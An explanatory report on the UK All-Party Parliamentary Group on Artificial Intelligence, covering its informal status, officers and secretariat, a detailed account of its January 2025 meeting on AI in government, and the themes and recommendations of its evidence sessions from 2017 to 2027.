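# The UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI: its evidence meetings and yearly themes

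## What is the APPG on AI, and how does an evidence meeting work?

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is an informal group of UK MPs and peers who share an interest in AI. It dates from January 2017. About six times a year, it invites speakers from companies, universities and public bodies to a committee room in Parliament to give evidence on a theme announced in advance. Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank, organises the meetings and publishes a report on each one.

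Parliament's register appears to have listed more than 500 all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) in June 2025, according to *APPG Register Changes*, a comparison of successive editions by the British civic technology charity mySociety. Their subjects include beer, jazz and carbon monoxide. Members of either House can form a group if they register it and follow the rules on officers, meetings and outside money.

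### Status and powers

Even when registered, APPGs "have no official status within Parliament", according to the standard note in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, a copy of the group's register entry up to May 2024.

Select committees have a formal status that APPGs lack. The Commons or the Lords appoints each committee, provides clerks to staff it and gives it the power to send for people, papers and records. Parliamentary privilege protects its witnesses. By convention, the government must reply to its reports, normally within two months. In spring 2026, for example, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which both Houses appoint, had an inquiry open on human rights and the regulation of AI. Written submissions to the inquiry become numbered parliamentary documents, and one appeared in April in Parallel Parliament's alert on the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill.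 An APPG can invite a minister or a chief executive, but they can decline, and the government does not have to reply to its reports.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who has co-chaired the APPG from the start, also chaired the select committee on AI that the Lords appointed in June 2017. That committee reported in April 2018 and had a formal government reply by the summer. The APPG has worked on the same subject for almost ten years but is not entitled to a formal government reply.

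Big Innovation Centre describes the group in grander terms. In its 2026–27 brochure, APPG AI calls itself the "only permanent, authoritative voice" in Parliament on all AI-related matters. An older membership leaflet from APPG AI (2023) has the same phrase without "only", which is the easiest part to refute. In June 2023 the all-party group on data analytics launched its own report on AI, *An Ethical AI Future*, at an event in Parliament chaired by Lord Clement-Jones. The event appears in the list of meetings kept by that group's secretariat, Policy Connect (2024). Another related group, the Data and Emerging Technologies APPG, registered on 13 April 2026, according to its page on Parallel Parliament.

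"Permanent" is also doubtful, because APPGs lapse when Parliament dissolves for an election, and members who want to carry on must set the group up again. The AI group's old register entry ends on 30 May 2024, the day of the dissolution, and the next general meeting on the register was on 21 October. The group may be "authoritative" by reputation, but Parliament has not given it that status.

The back page of the same brochure goes further, stating that Big Innovation Centre "is appointed by the UK Parliament" as secretariat. Parliament does not appoint the secretariats of APPGs. Each group finds its own and declares the help as an outside benefit. For example, the annual form that Policy Connect (2026) completed for another group requires an estimate, in price bands, of the value of staff time "donated to the group". Big Innovation Centre's own entries followed this pattern until recently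 and listed the organisations that paid it. The brochure's opening page does correctly describe APPGs as informal groups that members run for themselves.

### Founding and officers

The group was formed in January 2017, after an extraordinary general meeting in 2016, according to the think tank Big Innovation Centre's web page about its role, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*. The group entered the register on 29 March 2017. Its registered purpose is to address the economic, social and ethical implications of developing and implementing AI.

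Stephen Metcalfe, then Conservative MP for South Basildon and East Thurrock, and Lord Clement-Jones were the first co-chairs. APPG AI (2023) still listed both as chairs in its programme for 2023–24, along with many vice-chairs, most of whom soon left. Fifteen officers came off the register on 13 December 2023, as new rules limited every APPG to four. Metcalfe lost his seat at the 2024 election, and by October of that year APPG AI (2024) listed Allison Gardner, the Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent South, in his place.

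The 2026–27 brochure still lists Gardner and Lord Clement-Jones as co-chairs. The vice-chairs are Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, and Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative peer, which gives the group the four officers it is permitted. The brochure also lists two honorary vice-chairs, Lord Taylor of Warwick and Baroness Uddin, and names 30 other MPs and 13 other peers as members. The official record, though less complete, is consistent with this. Gardner was the registered contact in June 2025, and according to mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* for February 2026, the officers did not change at the annual general meeting of 26 January 2026. That edition also shows no registered benefits for the group, as the previous year's entry for the secretariat no longer appears.

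### The secretariat and the advisory board

People who are not parliamentarians do most of the work. The secretariat delivers the programme, produces the publications, handles what the brochure calls "advocacy and outreach", and manages relations with partner organisations. Birgitte Andersen, Big Innovation Centre's chief executive, is also the rapporteur, responsible for the written account of a meeting. This arrangement is common among APPGs. On the registration form that Policy Connect (2024) filed for a group of its own, the chair is automatically the main contact, but the group may name someone outside Parliament for public enquiries.

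The advisory board meets four times a year to comment on the group's work and shape its strategy with the officers. The current brochure lists 20 members. Thirteen come from companies and professional firms, among them Meta, BT, Santander and Deloitte, and four from universities. The remaining three represent the standards body BSI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute. The board has no vote in Parliament and no power over the officers, but it has informal influence because its members discuss the programme each quarter with the people who decide it, and many of their employers have also been among the supporters, the organisations that pay for the secretariat.

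### From the programme to the published brief

Each meeting begins with a page in the programme that gives its date, theme and questions. The number of questions varies widely. For the session on AI Growth Zones, areas the government has marked out for data centres, the 2026–27 programme lists 24 questions under eight headings, from computing infrastructure to regional inequality. Speakers choose the questions that suit them. A panel could not cover all 24 in an evening, and the secretariat does not seem to expect it to. In the brief for one meeting, it explained that the questions were there "to inspire the discussion".

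Speakers attend by invitation. This is one of the larger differences from a select committee, which normally publishes a call for evidence that anyone may answer. The secretariat manages the speaker list and contacts, and the officers and advisory board help choose the topics.

The group usually holds its evidence meetings early on Monday evenings. All seven of its own evidence meetings on the 2026 timetable fall on Mondays, and each of the year's four advisory board meetings shares a date with one of them. The group's brochure gives the standing quota as six evidence meetings on one page and "at least" six on another. Joint events with other bodies, such as a breakfast briefing planned with four digital regulators, are additional. The session of 26 January 2026 ran from 5 to 7 pm in Committee Room 1 of the House of Lords, according to APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026). A co-chair presides,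 the invited speakers make opening statements, and a discussion follows in which audience members can also ask questions.

The secretariat then publishes a parliamentary brief and sends it to policymakers. It also keeps transcripts, videos and photographs on Pavilion, its own membership platform. The reports are public, and the secretariat advertises full access to the video archive as a benefit for "Associates", people from outside Parliament who join the group's network.

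This format has changed over the years. The group issued theme reports in 2017 and met online from 2020 to 2022. Its meetings are now back in Parliament, and each brief is labelled "transcript and summary". According to the same introductory page, the document "exclusively contains crucial discussion elements". It consists of edited statements with summaries by the secretariat, so it should not be read as a full transcript. A select committee's transcript of oral evidence, by contrast, gives every question with the name of the member who asked it.

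### A worked example: 20 January 2025

Gardner and Lord Clement-Jones chaired the meeting on AI in government and welfare, which ran from 5.30 to 7 pm in Committee Room 1. More than 70 people attended, according to APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025), a 60-page brief published the same month. The group photograph shows four parliamentarians: the two co-chairs, the Bishop of Oxford and Baroness Uddin.

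Four questions were on the table:

- Where can AI make government services and welfare programmes more efficient and effective, and which risks need mitigation?
- How can the public sector build data infrastructure and AI tools that people can trust?
- Where should the boundary lie between human decisions and AI intervention?
- Which guardrails should apply when government uses AI in decisions, above all those that affect basic welfare?

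Jon Atkin, a member of the advisory board and chief executive of Favom, a small British technology company, opened the meeting. He recalled visiting a hospital records library about 25 years earlier, which had 1.2 million patient files and more than 130 staff. There he saw two large boxes, packed for the next day's clinics, that held the notes of one six-month-old baby. The paediatrician admitted that nobody could read that much paper. Favom began by digitising such records and now uses AI to summarise them and put the important items first. Atkin stressed that the system does not diagnose.

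Atkin's main complaint was that public bodies buy from familiar brands, and that small firms fail to meet entry thresholds that have little to do with the quality of what they offer. He also objected to "black box marketing", his term for selling AI on its powers while revealing little about how it works. Atkin has an interest in the point about small firms, since he runs one and a sister company operates a procurement framework for others like it, but the point is a common one and may well be right.

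Rachel Astall, chief customer officer of the social enterprise Beam, described Magic Notes, a tool that records a conversation between a social worker and a client and drafts a report for the social worker to check. Astall said that social workers spend more than three days a week on administration and that the tool saves each user over eight hours of it. She attributed the savings figure to evaluations by local authorities and by a team under Rob Procter of the University of Warwick, which makes it better supported than a typical vendor's claim.

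Her national projection is weaker. She said that if 100,000 frontline workers used the tool, the public sector would save more than £40 million a week and more than 7,500 years of time annually. The money saved works out at £50 an hour, which assumes that every freed hour is worth its full cost. The figure of 7,500 years is hard to reproduce, because saving 100,000 people eight hours a week comes to about 41.6 million hours a year, which is roughly 4,750 calendar years or more than 20,000 working years. The secretariat included both figures in its summary without comment and added an annual total of £2 billion.

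Astall was more persuasive on why such tools fail. Beam has worked with councils whose social workers still carry Nokia 3310s, and software introduced there without training or local support will go unused. She asked the government to endorse a "test and learn" approach, which would mean giving frontline experience the same weight as technical expertise, letting newcomers compete with incumbents, making safe trials easier to buy, and publishing the results of pilots.

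Morgan Rees, a vice president at the consultancy Capgemini, distinguished between AI that makes a service faster and AI that makes it better. His example of speed was the inspection of large military assets, where drones film for hundreds of hours and generative AI had cut inspection times by 75%. His example of a better service came from a country he did not name, where software had searched aerial images for swimming pools that owners had failed to declare for property tax. It found over 20,000 in the pilot regions, worth nearly €100 million in recoverable revenue. Rees expected the next systems to act as well as read. He called them "large action models", though most people now call them agents. He suggested such a system could find an undeclared pool and then start the legal proceedings by itself.

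The other three speakers were Cosmina Dorobantu, who co-directed the public policy programme at the Alan Turing Institute; David Fearne, global director of generative AI at the consultancy Cognizant; and Colonel Hugh Eaton of the Ministry of Defence. Half the panel came from Favom, Capgemini and Cognizant, which all supported the group that year.

The secretariat used this evidence to draw up action points for government under ten headings, and further lists for six other groups, from start-ups to citizens. Some points clearly came from speakers. Atkin and Astall had both asked for procurement reform, and Astall had proposed publishing the results of pilots. Other points concern an ethical framework for defence AI, regular audits for bias, support for open-source development, and the recommendations of Matt Clifford, presumably those in the AI Opportunities Action Plan that the government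 had published a week earlier. No point is attributed to a speaker or given a cost, a date or a responsible department.

It is also hard to tell how much of this the speakers said. According to the summary of his evidence, Atkin supports bias audits and open-source tools, but neither appears in his printed statement. The secretariat may have taken these points from the discussion, or it may have added them because a brief on public-sector AI would be expected to include them. The printed statements are therefore a safer source than the summaries for quoting witnesses.

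The brief states that AI should not make final decisions on welfare or human rights, but it also recommends automating passport applications and "benefit eligibility checks". The two can be reconciled if an official signs off every refusal, or perhaps every award. The action points do not specify which, and this detail matters most to people whose claims the software turns down.

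## Which themes did the group set each year?

Dates and themes are known for 49 sessions, including the January 2025 session on welfare. They run from the first meeting in March 2017 to one due in November 2027. The earliest themes were general questions about what AI is and who should be accountable for it. By 2023 most sessions dealt with the use of AI in a particular sector, and from 2025 defence, infrastructure and the UK's dependence on foreign technology took up more of the programme.

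In the table, "held" means a brief, a theme report or an outside account confirms the session, and "planned" means the only evidence is a timetable or an announcement. Many planned sessions may well have gone ahead, since Big Innovation Centre promises a public brief on every meeting and briefs probably exist for much of 2023 and 2024. Web searches found no timetable for any year from 2018 to 2022, and the table has no entry for 2019 or 2020.

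| Date | Theme | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2017 | What is AI? | Held |
| 27 March 2017 | Ethics and legal: decision making and moral issues | Held |
| 26 June 2017 | Ethics and legal: data capitalism | Held |
| 10 July 2017 | Markets and AI-enabled business models | Held |
| 11 September 2017 | Governance, social and organisational perspective | Held |
| 16 October 2017 | Inequality, education, skills and jobs | Held |
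| 30 October 2017 | International perspective and exemplars | Held |
| 22 January 2018 | Data protection and data governance | Planned |
| April 2021 | Data governance in the post-Brexit era | Held |
| March 2022 | Feedback on the National AI Strategy | Held |
| 23 January 2023 | AI in the boardroom | Planned |
| 13 March 2023 | Big Brother or big benefit? Consumer intelligence and data analytics | Planned |
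| 15 May 2023 | What should our AI industrial strategy be? | Planned |
| 13 June 2023 | Feedback on the AI white paper (panel) | Planned |
| 11 September 2023 | AI in education | Planned |
| 23 October 2023 | AI and the UN Sustainable Development Goals | Planned |
| 13 November 2023 | AI in healthcare and telehealth | Planned |
| 22 January 2024 | Generative AI and intellectual property | Planned |
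| 26 February 2024 | Government response to the white paper consultation | Planned |
| 11 March 2024 | AI in professional services: finance and law | Planned |
| 26 March 2024 | Citizen participation, disinformation and deepfakes | Planned |
| 13 May 2024 | Smart cities and clean technologies | Planned |
| 21 October 2024 | The global AI talent shortage | Planned |
| 11 November 2024 | AI in science | Planned |
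| 2 December 2024 | AI and our spiritual and cultural lives | Planned |
| 20 January 2025 | AI and government | Held |
| 10 March 2025 | AI, cybersecurity and data privacy | Planned |
| 12 May 2025 | AI regulation, ethics and governance | Planned |
| 12 May or 5 June 2025 | How can privacy power the AI revolution? | Held |
| 16 June 2025 | AI and intellectual property | Planned |
| 8 September 2025 | AI in military and defence | Held |
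| 20 October 2025 | AI in finance and insurance | Held |
| 17 November 2025 | AI and mental health: a cause or cure? | Planned |
| 26 January 2026 | Horizon scanning | Held |
| 9 March 2026 | AI Growth Zones | Planned |
| 28 April 2026 | AI and fusion energy (joint event) | Planned |
| 18 May 2026 | AI and technology sovereignty | Planned |
| 15 June 2026 | Youth perspectives on AI | Planned |
| 18 June 2026 | Consumer interests in AI (joint event) | Planned |
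| 7 September 2026 | AI without borders | Planned |
| 19 October 2026 | Autonomous vehicles | Planned |
| 16 November 2026 | AI in welfare and citizen support | Planned |
| 25 January 2027 | AI in robotics and manufacturing | Planned |
| 8 March 2027 | The hardware of AI | Planned |
| 10 May 2027 | AI and the future of human autonomy | Planned |
| 14 June 2027 | AI in education | Planned |
| 6 September 2027 | AI and national security revisited | Planned |
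| 10 or 18 October 2027 | AI and the environment | Planned |
| 22 November 2027 | AI and economic inequalities | Planned |

### The first year and the six policy areas

The 2017 meetings were introductory. The group began with definitions on 20 March (APPG AI, *What is AI*, 2017) and discussed the ethics of decisions made by machines a week later. After the general election in June, it discussed the commercial use of personal data and then business models, the subject of APPG AI's *Markets and AI-Enabled Business Models* (2017). It covered governance and jobs in the autumn, and examples from abroad at the last meeting.

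The group's papers differ on two points. A leaflet from that autumn, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI* (2017), dates the fifth meeting "Monday, 5 September", but 5 September 2017 was a Tuesday. Monday 11 September, the date in APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017), is more likely to be right. The leaflet also lists the Christmas reception as an eighth evidence meeting, while the year-end findings from APPG AI (2017) give the total as seven.

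Those findings sorted the year's evidence into six policy areas:

- Data, which took in privacy, consent and a person's right to an explanation of an automated decision.
- Infrastructure, from broadband and 5G to road sensors for self-driving cars.
- Skills, where the worry was a shortage of talent both at home and from abroad.
- Innovation and entrepreneurship, because few British firms had adopted AI and promising start-ups often left or sold to foreign companies.
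- Trade, meaning a shift from e-commerce to what the group called "AI-commerce".
- Accountability for algorithms whose reasoning nobody can follow.

The areas do not match the meetings exactly. Infrastructure, for example, had not had its own meeting, and the publication closest to trade was a separate think piece, *Future of Trade*.

An APPG AI leaflet lists the same six areas, with slightly longer names, as the focus for 2018. The first meeting of that year, in January, was to cover data. ThoughtRiver, a contract-review software company with a speaker on the panel, announced the questions in advance. They covered consumer protection, how to prepare for the EU's new data protection law (GDPR), whether and how to enforce the right to an explanation, and what data governance should look like. The group may have planned one meeting for each area, since it held roughly six a year, but this single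 meeting is weak evidence of that.

The list then grew. By 2021, facial recognition and national security had replaced trade, according to APPG AI's membership leaflet. The 2023–24 programme has nine policy areas, including health care, climate change and "information superiority", a military term for knowing more than an opponent does. Because the list is so broad, the theme and questions of each session from 2023 are a better guide to what the group wanted to discuss.

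### Themes taken from government papers

The group took several themes from recent government publications. APPG AI's *Data Governance in the Post-Brexit Era* (2021) reports on a session about the National Data Strategy, which ministers had issued in September 2020, and has a subtitle about whether the strategy was "ambitious enough". APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022) came six months after the National AI Strategy.

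The government's March 2023 white paper on regulating AI prompted two sessions. The group asked its panel on 13 June 2023 what the paper included, what it left out, and how the UK could lead in AI governance. On 6 February 2024, the government published its response to the consultation. The group's next programme lists a session on that response for 26 February, with the technology minister Saqib Bhatti attending.

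In 2025 the group planned to discuss the government's AI action plan and the EU's AI Act in May, and the government's copyright proposals in June. The copyright session, subtitled "What now three months on?", was planned for almost four months after the consultation closed. Of all these sessions, only the June 2023 panel fell during an open consultation, which had eight days left. The others came too late to feed into a formal consultation, but they could still influence what ministers did next.

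### Sector by sector in 2023 and 2024

The topics on the 2023 timetable were more practical than those of 2017. The first was AI in executive decisions and how far company boards had adopted rules for it. The September session was on whether ChatGPT and similar tools had changed teaching. The November session was on how the National Health Service could choose the best telehealth products and manage its partnerships with their makers. Even the session on the UN's development goals included the practical question of whether the computing power AI needs would cancel out some of its benefits.

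An evening meeting in March 2024 covered both finance and law. One question was whether clients would be more likely to choose a law firm that used AI. Later sessions covered recruitment and scientific research, but the group also discussed broader subjects that year, including deepfakes in an election year and, in December, the effect of AI on spiritual life.

The 2023–24 programme listed five sessions for 2024, but only the one on finance and law kept both its subject and its date. Smart cities moved from January to May, replacing a session on virtual reality and the metaverse, and the metaverse does not appear in any later programme. AI in science replaced a November session that would have returned to the opening question of 2017 by asking how AI had changed in seven years.

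The five sessions from January to May 2024 very probably took place. The programme that lists them names Allison Gardner as co-chair, so it dates from after her election that July, and the secretariat had little reason to include a page on a past meeting that never happened. The programme prints some dates away from the session titles, but the earlier plan had finance and law on 11 March, which leaves 22 January for intellectual property.

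### New subjects and postponed ones

The themes for 2025 were closer to the work of the state. APPG AI's briefs confirm three of the seven sessions in its 2025–26 programme: government in January, military and defence in September (*AI in Military and Defence*, 2025), and finance and insurance in October (*AI in Finance & Insurance*, 2025). The programme misdates the finance session to October 2026. The session's planned title ended with "for sustainability", which the published brief omits.

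An extra event on privacy is not in the timetable. The text of APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) dates the event to 12 May, the same day as the session on regulation, but its file name gives 5 June. The secretariat may have reused the introduction from another brief without changing the date.

To make room for new subjects, the group repeatedly put off less urgent ones:

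| Theme | Date in the 2024–25 programme | Date in the 2025–26 programme | Date in the 2026–27 programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 16 June 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| Robotics and manufacturing | 20 October 2025 | 11 May 2026 | 25 January 2027 |
| The hardware of AI | 10 November 2025 | 19 October 2026 | 8 March 2027 |
| The UK's leadership in AI | 8 September 2025 | 16 November 2026 | 7 September 2026 |
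| Economic inequalities | None | 7 September 2026 | 22 November 2027 |

AI Growth Zones, which the government announced in January 2025, replaced autonomous vehicles as the subject for March 2026, and sovereignty replaced manufacturing in May. A listing more than a year ahead is therefore weak evidence of a meeting's date or subject. The secretariat seems to reuse some pages without much editing, since the same question about skills gaps appears twice under the manufacturing session in all three programmes.

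### The eight headings of 2026–27

APPG AI's current programme sorts 32 "key areas" under eight headings. Its two-year timetable has 14 evidence meetings, not counting joint events.

| Heading | Subjects with a session | Subjects without one |
|---|---|---|
| AI futures and horizon scanning | Next wave of AI (January 2026); hardware (March 2027) | Generative AI; combined AI, blockchain, cloud and data systems |
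| Infrastructure, sovereignty and national capability | Growth Zones (March 2026); sovereignty (May 2026) | Data infrastructure; data governance and privacy; smart cities |
| Geopolitics and global leadership | AI without borders (September 2026); national security (September 2027) | Cyber security |
| UK economy, industry and workforce | Robotics (January 2027); inequalities (November 2027) | Finance and law; corporate governance; skills; the gig economy |
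| Society and public services | Welfare (November 2026); education (June 2027) | Health; culture and spiritual life |
| Law, ethics and safety | Autonomous vehicles (October 2026); human autonomy (May 2027) | AI safety and standards; facial recognition; misinformation and deepfakes |
| Sustainability and the environment | Climate and green growth (October 2027) | Environmental modelling |
| Diverse perspectives and inclusion | Youth (June 2026) | Inclusive markets; the UK AI Action Plan |

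Six headings have two sessions each and the last two have one each, which suggests that the secretariat divided the dates by heading. Eighteen subjects have no meeting of their own, though some come up in other sessions. For example, the welfare page includes questions on police use of facial recognition and a note on deepfakes, and the environment session covers monitoring and prediction.

Health has only passing mentions, in a question on whether NHS purchasing could encourage AI adoption and in another on poorer people's access to care, though it had its own evening in the 2023 timetable. AI safety has not had its own evening in any of the timetables for 2017 or for 2023 to 2027, although the group has listed it as a topic in every programme since 2024–25. The closest match is one of the 18 questions for the January 2026 session, about how to evaluate more general AI systems, align them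 with the goals people intend, and deploy them safely. The heading that includes safety has two sessions, one on self-driving cars, with questions on testing and certification, and one on human autonomy.

The page on human autonomy also shows how a theme gets chosen. It still includes what looks like the original pitch, which described the theme as "a uniquely fresh and necessary addition" because no existing meeting dealt with it. The case for other themes is more direct. The sovereignty session is about the UK's reliance on American cloud companies and capital, and which parts of the technology the country should control itself. The page for the youth session includes a complaint that billionaires and entrepreneurs drive the AI agenda, and the one on inequalities includes a question about universal basic income.

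### Joint events, and what took place in 2026

The current edition of APPG AI's 2026–27 programme adds two joint events to an earlier edition that had none. It also schedules the sovereignty session a week later than the earlier edition's date of 11 May.

The first, on 28 April 2026, was with the all-party group on fusion energy. Its five questions covered how AI is helping fusion research and when fusion might realistically help to power data centres. The meeting was also meant to introduce fusion to parliamentarians new to the field.

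The second was a breakfast briefing on 18 June with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four UK regulators coordinate their work: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom. Gardner was to host the briefing, and Kate Jones, the forum's chief executive, was to chair a panel on protecting consumers while encouraging the use of AI.

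The year's first session, on 26 January, is the best documented. The group published a brief, and St Edmund's College, Cambridge (2026) reported that one of its fellows had attended. The law firm CMS, which has a seat on the advisory board, published a summary, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), four days after the meeting.

It is unclear whether the sessions due on 7 September, 19 October and 16 November 2026 took place. Web searches found no brief or outside report for the September and October meetings, and there is no confirmation of the November one. This is only weak evidence that the sessions did not happen, because the secretariat can be slow to post its briefs. It appears to have posted the September 2025 brief only in January 2026.

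The programme lists the environment session for 10 October 2027 on the session's own page but for 18 October in the overview. The overview is probably correct, because the 18th is a Monday, the group's usual day, and the 10th is a Sunday.

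## What did speakers say, and what did the group recommend?

Speakers have agreed most readily that Britain needs more skills and a better-informed public. Their main disagreement has been over whether AI needs its own laws, which divided the group's third meeting in 2017 and came up again in January 2026. The secretariat writes up the recommendations, which do not always match what most speakers argued.

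### Data and accountability

On 26 June 2017, six speakers discussed "data capitalism", an economy in which data about people is a main source of profit. The theme report, APPG AI's *Ethics and Legal in AI* (2017), divides their views into a "hard" approach of new legislation and a "soft" approach of guidance, education and better use of existing law.

Mark Skilton of Warwick Business School argued for new law. He said AI can alter data and act on it automatically, which makes it hard to tell which human is responsible for a result. He wanted a charter on the use of data in AI and rules that separate the right to see data from the right to use it for a particular purpose.

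Clive Gringras, a partner at the law firm CMS, gave four reasons against a law on AI alone. It would protect people harmed by AI but neglect those harmed in the same way by older technology, much as the Data Protection Act 1984 covered computer records but not paper files. Companies would waste effort arguing that their products fell outside the definition of AI. British firms might avoid developing AI, and would then use foreign products instead. The UK also already had plenty of data law, and the EU's GDPR was on its way. The point about equal protection is a good one, since an unfair refusal does the same damage whether a clerk or a program made it. But it does not address Skilton's worry that AI makes the responsible person harder to find.

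Stewart Room of PwC and Maria Ioannidou, a competition lawyer at Queen Mary University of London, also preferred to start from existing law. Ioannidou accepted that consumers often face a "take it or leave it" choice over their data, but thought competition law could deal with much of that. Sir Gordon Duff, a former chairman of the medicines regulator, said most patients would donate their data for a social purpose and that failing to use it was also an ethical problem.

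Birgitte Andersen, who runs the secretariat, then set out her think tank's plan. She wanted data sharing to be part of the contract between citizen and state, so that anyone who refused to share data from a driverless car could not take it on the road. A data charter would state the permitted uses, and an official watchdog would enforce them. Of the six invited speakers, only Skilton is on record as asking for a charter, and Ioannidou warned against "bold pronouncements" about one. According to APPG AI, most people at the meeting nevertheless agreed on a charter, to follow a review of existing law, and the charter became an action point.

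Gringras also wanted developers to be free to train AI on copyright works without paying for licences. Almost nine years later, in January 2026, Mark Taylor of the law firm Osborne Clarke told the group that the courts and the government had still not settled the matter.

### What became of the 2017 recommendations

In its findings for 2017, APPG AI made one "key recommendation", which was to appoint a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. The minister would steer several new bodies, including an Office for AI, an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

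The government first put AI in a minister's title in March 2023, when Viscount Camrose became minister for AI and intellectual property. His post was in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, at the most junior ministerial rank. He has since joined the group. Kanishka Narayan, who answered questions on AI in February 2026, had the same rank in the same department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then the AI Council had closed and the department had absorbed the Office for AI. Coordination from the centre of government came later, when the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Andy Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

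The second proposal, a National Data Charter, would have defined how organisations could use and reuse data, and moved policy from protecting data towards releasing it. The group suggested that the Intellectual Property Office take this on. No government appears to have published such a charter. The National Data Strategy of 2020 and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 both encourage more use of data, as the group wanted, but neither is the single public statement of permitted uses that Andersen had in mind. The secretariat's January 2026 priorities include national data infrastructure for the NHS, energy and transport, but not the charter.

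The third proposal has made the most progress, at least in the public sector. The group asked for a standard way to record how algorithms reach decisions, and for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to audit companies. In 2021 the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to describe their tools, and in 2024 it made the standard compulsory for central departments. The standard does not cover companies, and its records describe a tool rather than each decision. The Centre, which the government renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024, never became an auditor, and companies still have no general duty to commission audits of their AI.

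All of these ideas had other advocates, and the dates alone do not show that the group influenced any of the changes.

### Jobs

Eight speakers discussed jobs and inequality before an audience of 131 on 16 October 2017. Their statements are in APPG AI's *Inequality, Education, Skills, and Jobs* (2017).

Calum Chace, who writes books on the future of AI, predicted that more than half the population would be unemployable within 30 years. He argued that when earlier machines replaced physical labour, people moved to work that needed thought, but thinking machines would leave them no other kind of work to move to. He compared workers to horses, whose number in America fell from 21.5 million in 1915 to about 2 million a century later. He expected self-driving vehicles to arrive between 2021 and 2025 and quickly put a million British drivers out of work, followed by a political panic. He asked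 the government to fund think tanks to prepare a plan.

John Hawksworth, chief UK economist at PwC, was less certain. PwC had estimated that up to 30% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s, with a risk of 46% for people with GCSEs or less and 12% for graduates. These figures measured what machines could technically do. Cost and regulation would slow automation, and higher productivity would raise incomes, which people would spend on services that are hard to automate. PwC therefore called the net effect on employment "unclear". Chace and Hawksworth differed over whether enough of those services would remain hard to automate, as Chace did not believe there was an undiscovered supply of jobs that machines could never do.

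Olly Buston of the think tank Future Advocacy had broken the risk down by parliamentary constituency and found between 22% and 39% of jobs at high risk. He said the former industrial districts of the Midlands and the North would be hit worst, although Hayes and Harlington, beside Heathrow airport, topped his list.

Other speakers thought the total mattered less than the transition. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, expected 5 to 15 years of financial and mental strain in either case, and wanted firms to bear some of the cost of retraining, as they do for carbon emissions. Shamus Rae of KPMG warned that lawyers, accountants and bankers would lose work too, with about one new engineering job for every four jobs displaced. Laura James of Doteveryone, a think tank on responsible technology, said AI was a tool whose effect on inequality would depend on how people used it.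 She argued that public bodies were poor at negotiating data contracts and could hand valuable public assets to private companies, citing the Royal Free Hospital's flawed agreement with Google DeepMind.

The date Chace gave for mass layoffs of drivers has passed without them happening. Call centres, which he also named, have shrunk slowly. Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), put global call-centre employment 5.3% below its 2023 peak. PwC's assumption that a degree offers protection was also wrong, because current AI writes, programs and analyses documents. Rae's warning about the professions looks more accurate. In January 2026 Bob De Caux, chief AI officer at the software company IFS, told the group that AI was taking over the junior tasks that teach new staff their trade.

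### Education

The 2017 speakers agreed that schools should teach more about AI. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, wanted pupils to learn about probability and neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most modern AI. She thought everyone should know roughly what such systems can and cannot do, but did not expect everyone to become a programmer, just as drivers need not be mechanics. Peter McOwan of Queen Mary said more than 75% of computer science teachers were not specialists, and the country needed to train another 8,000. The group adopted both ideas. Rae had complained that the existing computer science GCSE was the wrong qualification, and in November 2025 the government said it would replace that GCSE with a broader one in computing.

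The group returned to the subject of schools on 11 September 2023, just over nine months after the launch of ChatGPT. According to APPG AI's *Democratising Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Edward Fu of the language-learning company Duolingo argued that AI could give every pupil a personal tutor. He relied on a 1984 paper by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, which reported that one-to-one tutoring improved results by "2 sigma", or two standard deviations. At that level, the average tutored pupil would do better than about 98% of a conventional class. The secretariat's footnote mistakenly explains sigma as the symbol for a sum.

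Bloom's figure is probably also too high. In a 2011 review, Kurt VanLehn put the effect of human tutors at 0.79 standard deviations and that of intelligent tutoring software at 0.76. These results weaken Fu's headline claim but support his argument that software can come close to a human tutor.

Henry Ajder, a specialist in generative AI, was more worried about assessment. He said that neither experts nor software could reliably spot AI-written text, and that OpenAI's own detector had performed very badly. Exams that reward recall and fluent writing therefore no longer show what a pupil has learned. Rose Luckin of University College London thought AI could make access to good teaching more equal, but only if regulation stopped a few large companies from controlling it, as they had come to control social media.

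The group's eight recommendations included a national curriculum for AI literacy, more training for teachers and a taskforce to write a long-term strategy. The group asked ministers to put proven AI products into classrooms quickly, but also to spend on human teaching rather than automation. The secretariat did not explain which should come first when money is short.

It also surveyed members of its online platform. 52% disagreed that AI would turn teachers into assistants to online tools, and 48% agreed. The secretariat reported this as a majority for the importance of human teachers. The brief does not give the number of respondents, but every percentage in it is a multiple of four, which would fit 25 respondents, who would have split 13 to 12 on this question.

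### Health

No brief for the telehealth session planned for November 2023 appears to be public. The group held a health session a year earlier, on 14 November 2022. APPG AI's *Advanced Diagnostics* (2022) lists six speakers, including Dom Cushnan of the NHS AI Lab and Keith Grimes of Babylon Health, a telehealth company that collapsed the following year.

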